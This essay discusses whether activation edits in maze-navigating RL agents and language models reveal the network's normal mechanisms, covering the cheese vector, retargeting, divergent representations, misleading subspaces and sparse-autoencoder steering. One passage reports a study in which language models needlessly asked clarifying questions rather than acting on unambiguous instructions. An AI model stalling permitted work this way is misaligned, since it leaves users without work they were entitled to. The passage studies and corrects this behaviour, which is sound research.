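The team at first thought the cheese vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting it hides the cheese at one place in the image. Adding it would then signal "there is definitely cheese here", which changes little if the network already detects the cheese. In this case the edits favoured Grietzer's theory, because adding the vector did almost nothing and the vector transferred only to mazes with cheese in nearly the same place.

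Mini and colleagues also compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese from the maze. The mouse behaved the same way in both cases in mazes 0 and 12, but not in maze 7, a small U-shaped maze. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but "not the whole story".

The matches in mazes 0 and 12 are weaker evidence about perception than they seem. Whatever the activations represent, the match is automatic on the start square, and also on other squares if the cheese is far enough away. On the start square it would be just as exact in the last layer, where the network has nearly computed its move. The mismatch in maze 7 doesn't require a motivational explanation either, since a vector computed on the start square soon goes out of date in such a small maze.

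Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether the mouse fails to register the cheese or registers it but isn't attracted to it, because it would go to the corner either way. Its behaviour would differ between the two cases only if the network also used the cheese's location for something other than pursuit.

Another commenter suggested repeating the subtraction at every layer. Subtracting the cheese from the pixels trivially deletes it, and the method should keep working as long as the layers are mostly decoding the image. Planning would then begin at the layer where the method stops working. This is a good experiment, but the result would be hard to interpret. The method fails once activations depend jointly on the mouse and the cheese, which could happen because the network is planning or just because each activation covers more of the image.

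A cleaner experiment would train a new network on mazes in which the cheese's location has two uses. For example, cheese could earn a reward in mazes with green walls and a penalty in mazes with grey walls. The experimenter would find a channel that follows the cheese in both, then write a high value into it at a place without cheese:

| What the channel does | Green walls | Grey walls |
|---|---|---|
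| Records where the cheese is | Mouse approaches the place | Mouse avoids the place |
| Attracts the mouse to a place | Mouse approaches the place | Mouse approaches the place |

The result would apply only to the new network. In the existing network, a researcher could collect mazes with the cheese in the same place and compare channel 55's activity when the mouse goes to the cheese and when it doesn't. If the channel records only the cheese's location, its activity should be about equally strong in both groups.

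*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) separated a belief from a decision in language models. The models received an instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, and had to either act or ask a question. Most of the models usually asked which item the user meant even when only one fitted. In four of the five model families, the activations correctly showed that the request was unambiguous, but changing this "belief" had no effect on what the model did. Changing a separate direction, which predicted whether the model would ask, turned 72 to 100 per cent of the needless questions into correct actions across the five families. Changing random directions affected at most one case in 74.

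Those success rates required pushing the activations well past their usual value for acting. When Zavattari and colleagues moved them only to that value, the edit changed 12 to 20 per cent of cases in four of the families and 75 per cent in the fifth.

### Values the network never produces

Unusual activations are a problem for the inference because they can produce the predicted behaviour through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. Channel 55 is usually about 0.6 at the cheese, but the retargeting edit writes 5.5. Suppose that a later unit computes max(*s* − 3, 0) from the channel's value *s*, and that its output attracts the mouse. The unit outputs 0 for real cheese, so it plays no part in ordinary cheese-seeking, but the edit makes it output 2.5 and the mouse goes to the chosen place. An observer would wrongly conclude that the network normally finds cheese this way.

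*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit produce activations unlike those the network normally has. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour, or changes behaviour in situations nobody has tested. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that harmless and pernicious cases are hard to tell apart because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason. The researchers who edited the Heist agent raise this concern about their own single-channel edits.

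Keeping an edit small doesn't solve the problem, as Makelov and colleagues explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Their example requires one direction that varies with the input but has no effect on the later layers, and a second that never varies but would affect those layers if it did. An edit along a blend of the two can carry the variation from the first into the second.

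Here is a version with two activations, where the later layers use only the second. The edit takes the response along the direction (1, 1) from an image with cheese on the left and copies it into an image with cheese on the right:

| | First activation | Second activation | Used by later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese on the left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, with the response along (1, 1) copied from left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
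| Right, with both activations copied from left | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The later layers never distinguish left from right in ordinary play, but the edit makes it look as though they do. The edit has a length of 1.4, which is smaller than the natural difference of 2 between the two images, so checking its size would not reveal the problem.

The last row suggests copying the whole layer as a control. If editing one direction has a much larger effect than copying the whole layer, the edit may be using a route that is normally inactive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) applies this comparison to results that Makelov's group obtained on a language model. The group's deliberately misleading direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7 per cent, while copying the whole layer increased it by 8 per cent. This test is imperfect, because the direction that the group considered genuine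 also had a larger effect than copying the whole layer. In reply to Makelov's group, Wu and colleagues have argued that such effects can still be meaningful.

In the maze, copying the whole layer's activations from an image with the cheese moved is the same as moving the cheese, since the later layers work only from those activations. Mini and colleagues made this comparison to look for missing cheese channels, but it is also useful here because an edit with a stronger effect than real cheese would suggest an abnormal route. Moving the cheese worked better on average than any of their retargeting edits, so the averages show no such excess, although they could hide some squares where an edit is stronger than real cheese.

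The resampling results are better evidence that the network normally uses the cheese-tracking channels, because all the copied values come from real images. Even these edits can create unusual combinations, since the eleven channels then hold values from one maze and the other 117 hold values from another. The random-noise control can't rule out that an edit works through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

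Two further controls would test the 5.5 edit directly. The first writes 5.5 into channels that don't follow the cheese. If the mouse still goes to the chosen place, the effect has little to do with cheese. The second compares the later layers' activations after the edit with their activations when real cheese is in the same place. If the edit works through the normal route, it should change largely the same activations in the same direction. This comparison would also make the hypothetical unit that responds only above 3 easy to see.

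### From finding a feature to choosing an edit

Even a correct label may not show where to make an edit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models. They measured how well a description of each feature predicted which texts activate it, and how well strengthening the features steered the model. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.30, so the more interpretable of two autoencoders also steered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved by 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but its correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

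Steering can also seem to confirm a wrong label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature automatically labelled "references to coffee". It also responded to "coffin", and when they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead. The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff". Someone who tested it only on sentences about drinks could have concluded that the coffee label was right. In another case, strengthening a tennis feature changed the favourite sport the model named from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger edit produced tennis. These are selected examples from one model, so they don't show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues recommend focusing on the effects of changing a feature, and how reliably they can be predicted, instead of on what the feature represents.

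The work on needless questions shows that even when tests have identified the layers that affect a behavior, their location may be a poor guide to changing the weights. Zavattari and colleagues knew which layers affected the decision to ask, and trained a small addition to the weights in those layers only. In one model family, this met every criterion they had set in advance and did better than ordinary training on the same corrections. Ordinary training did better in three other families, and in the fifth the result varied from run to run. They twice wrote down a rule to predict which families would suit the local change, and both rules failed.

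Hilton's group partly avoided the gap between labels and effects by choosing directions that affected the value estimate.

### What the edits do establish

The buzzsaw edit supports the fairly strong claim that the CoinRun network uses this direction to dodge buzzsaws in ordinary play. The edit removes little more than a single channel, so it can't do much of the blending that misled observers of the language model. Zero is also probably an ordinary value for that channel. For both reasons, the edit is unlikely to activate a route that the network doesn't normally use.

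The cheese vector is weaker evidence about where the network stores its information, because it can change every channel in the layer, and all information about the cheese has to pass through that layer. More interestingly, one fixed vector works while the mouse walks through most of a maze, so the cheese must make a similar contribution to these activations wherever the mouse is. The resampling tests show that eleven channels carry much of the information about the cheese. The 5.5 edit is weaker evidence about how the mouse normally finds cheese.

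A correction can be useful even if it bypasses the network's normal mechanism, but how it works affects what one can expect in untested levels. If the buzzsaw edit works because the later layers rely on that channel to dodge buzzsaws, it should also work in new levels where buzzsaws activate the channel in the usual way. If setting an activation to 5.5 works because it crosses a threshold that no real image reaches, training never shaped the network's response to such values, so success in one maze is weak evidence that the edit will work in another.
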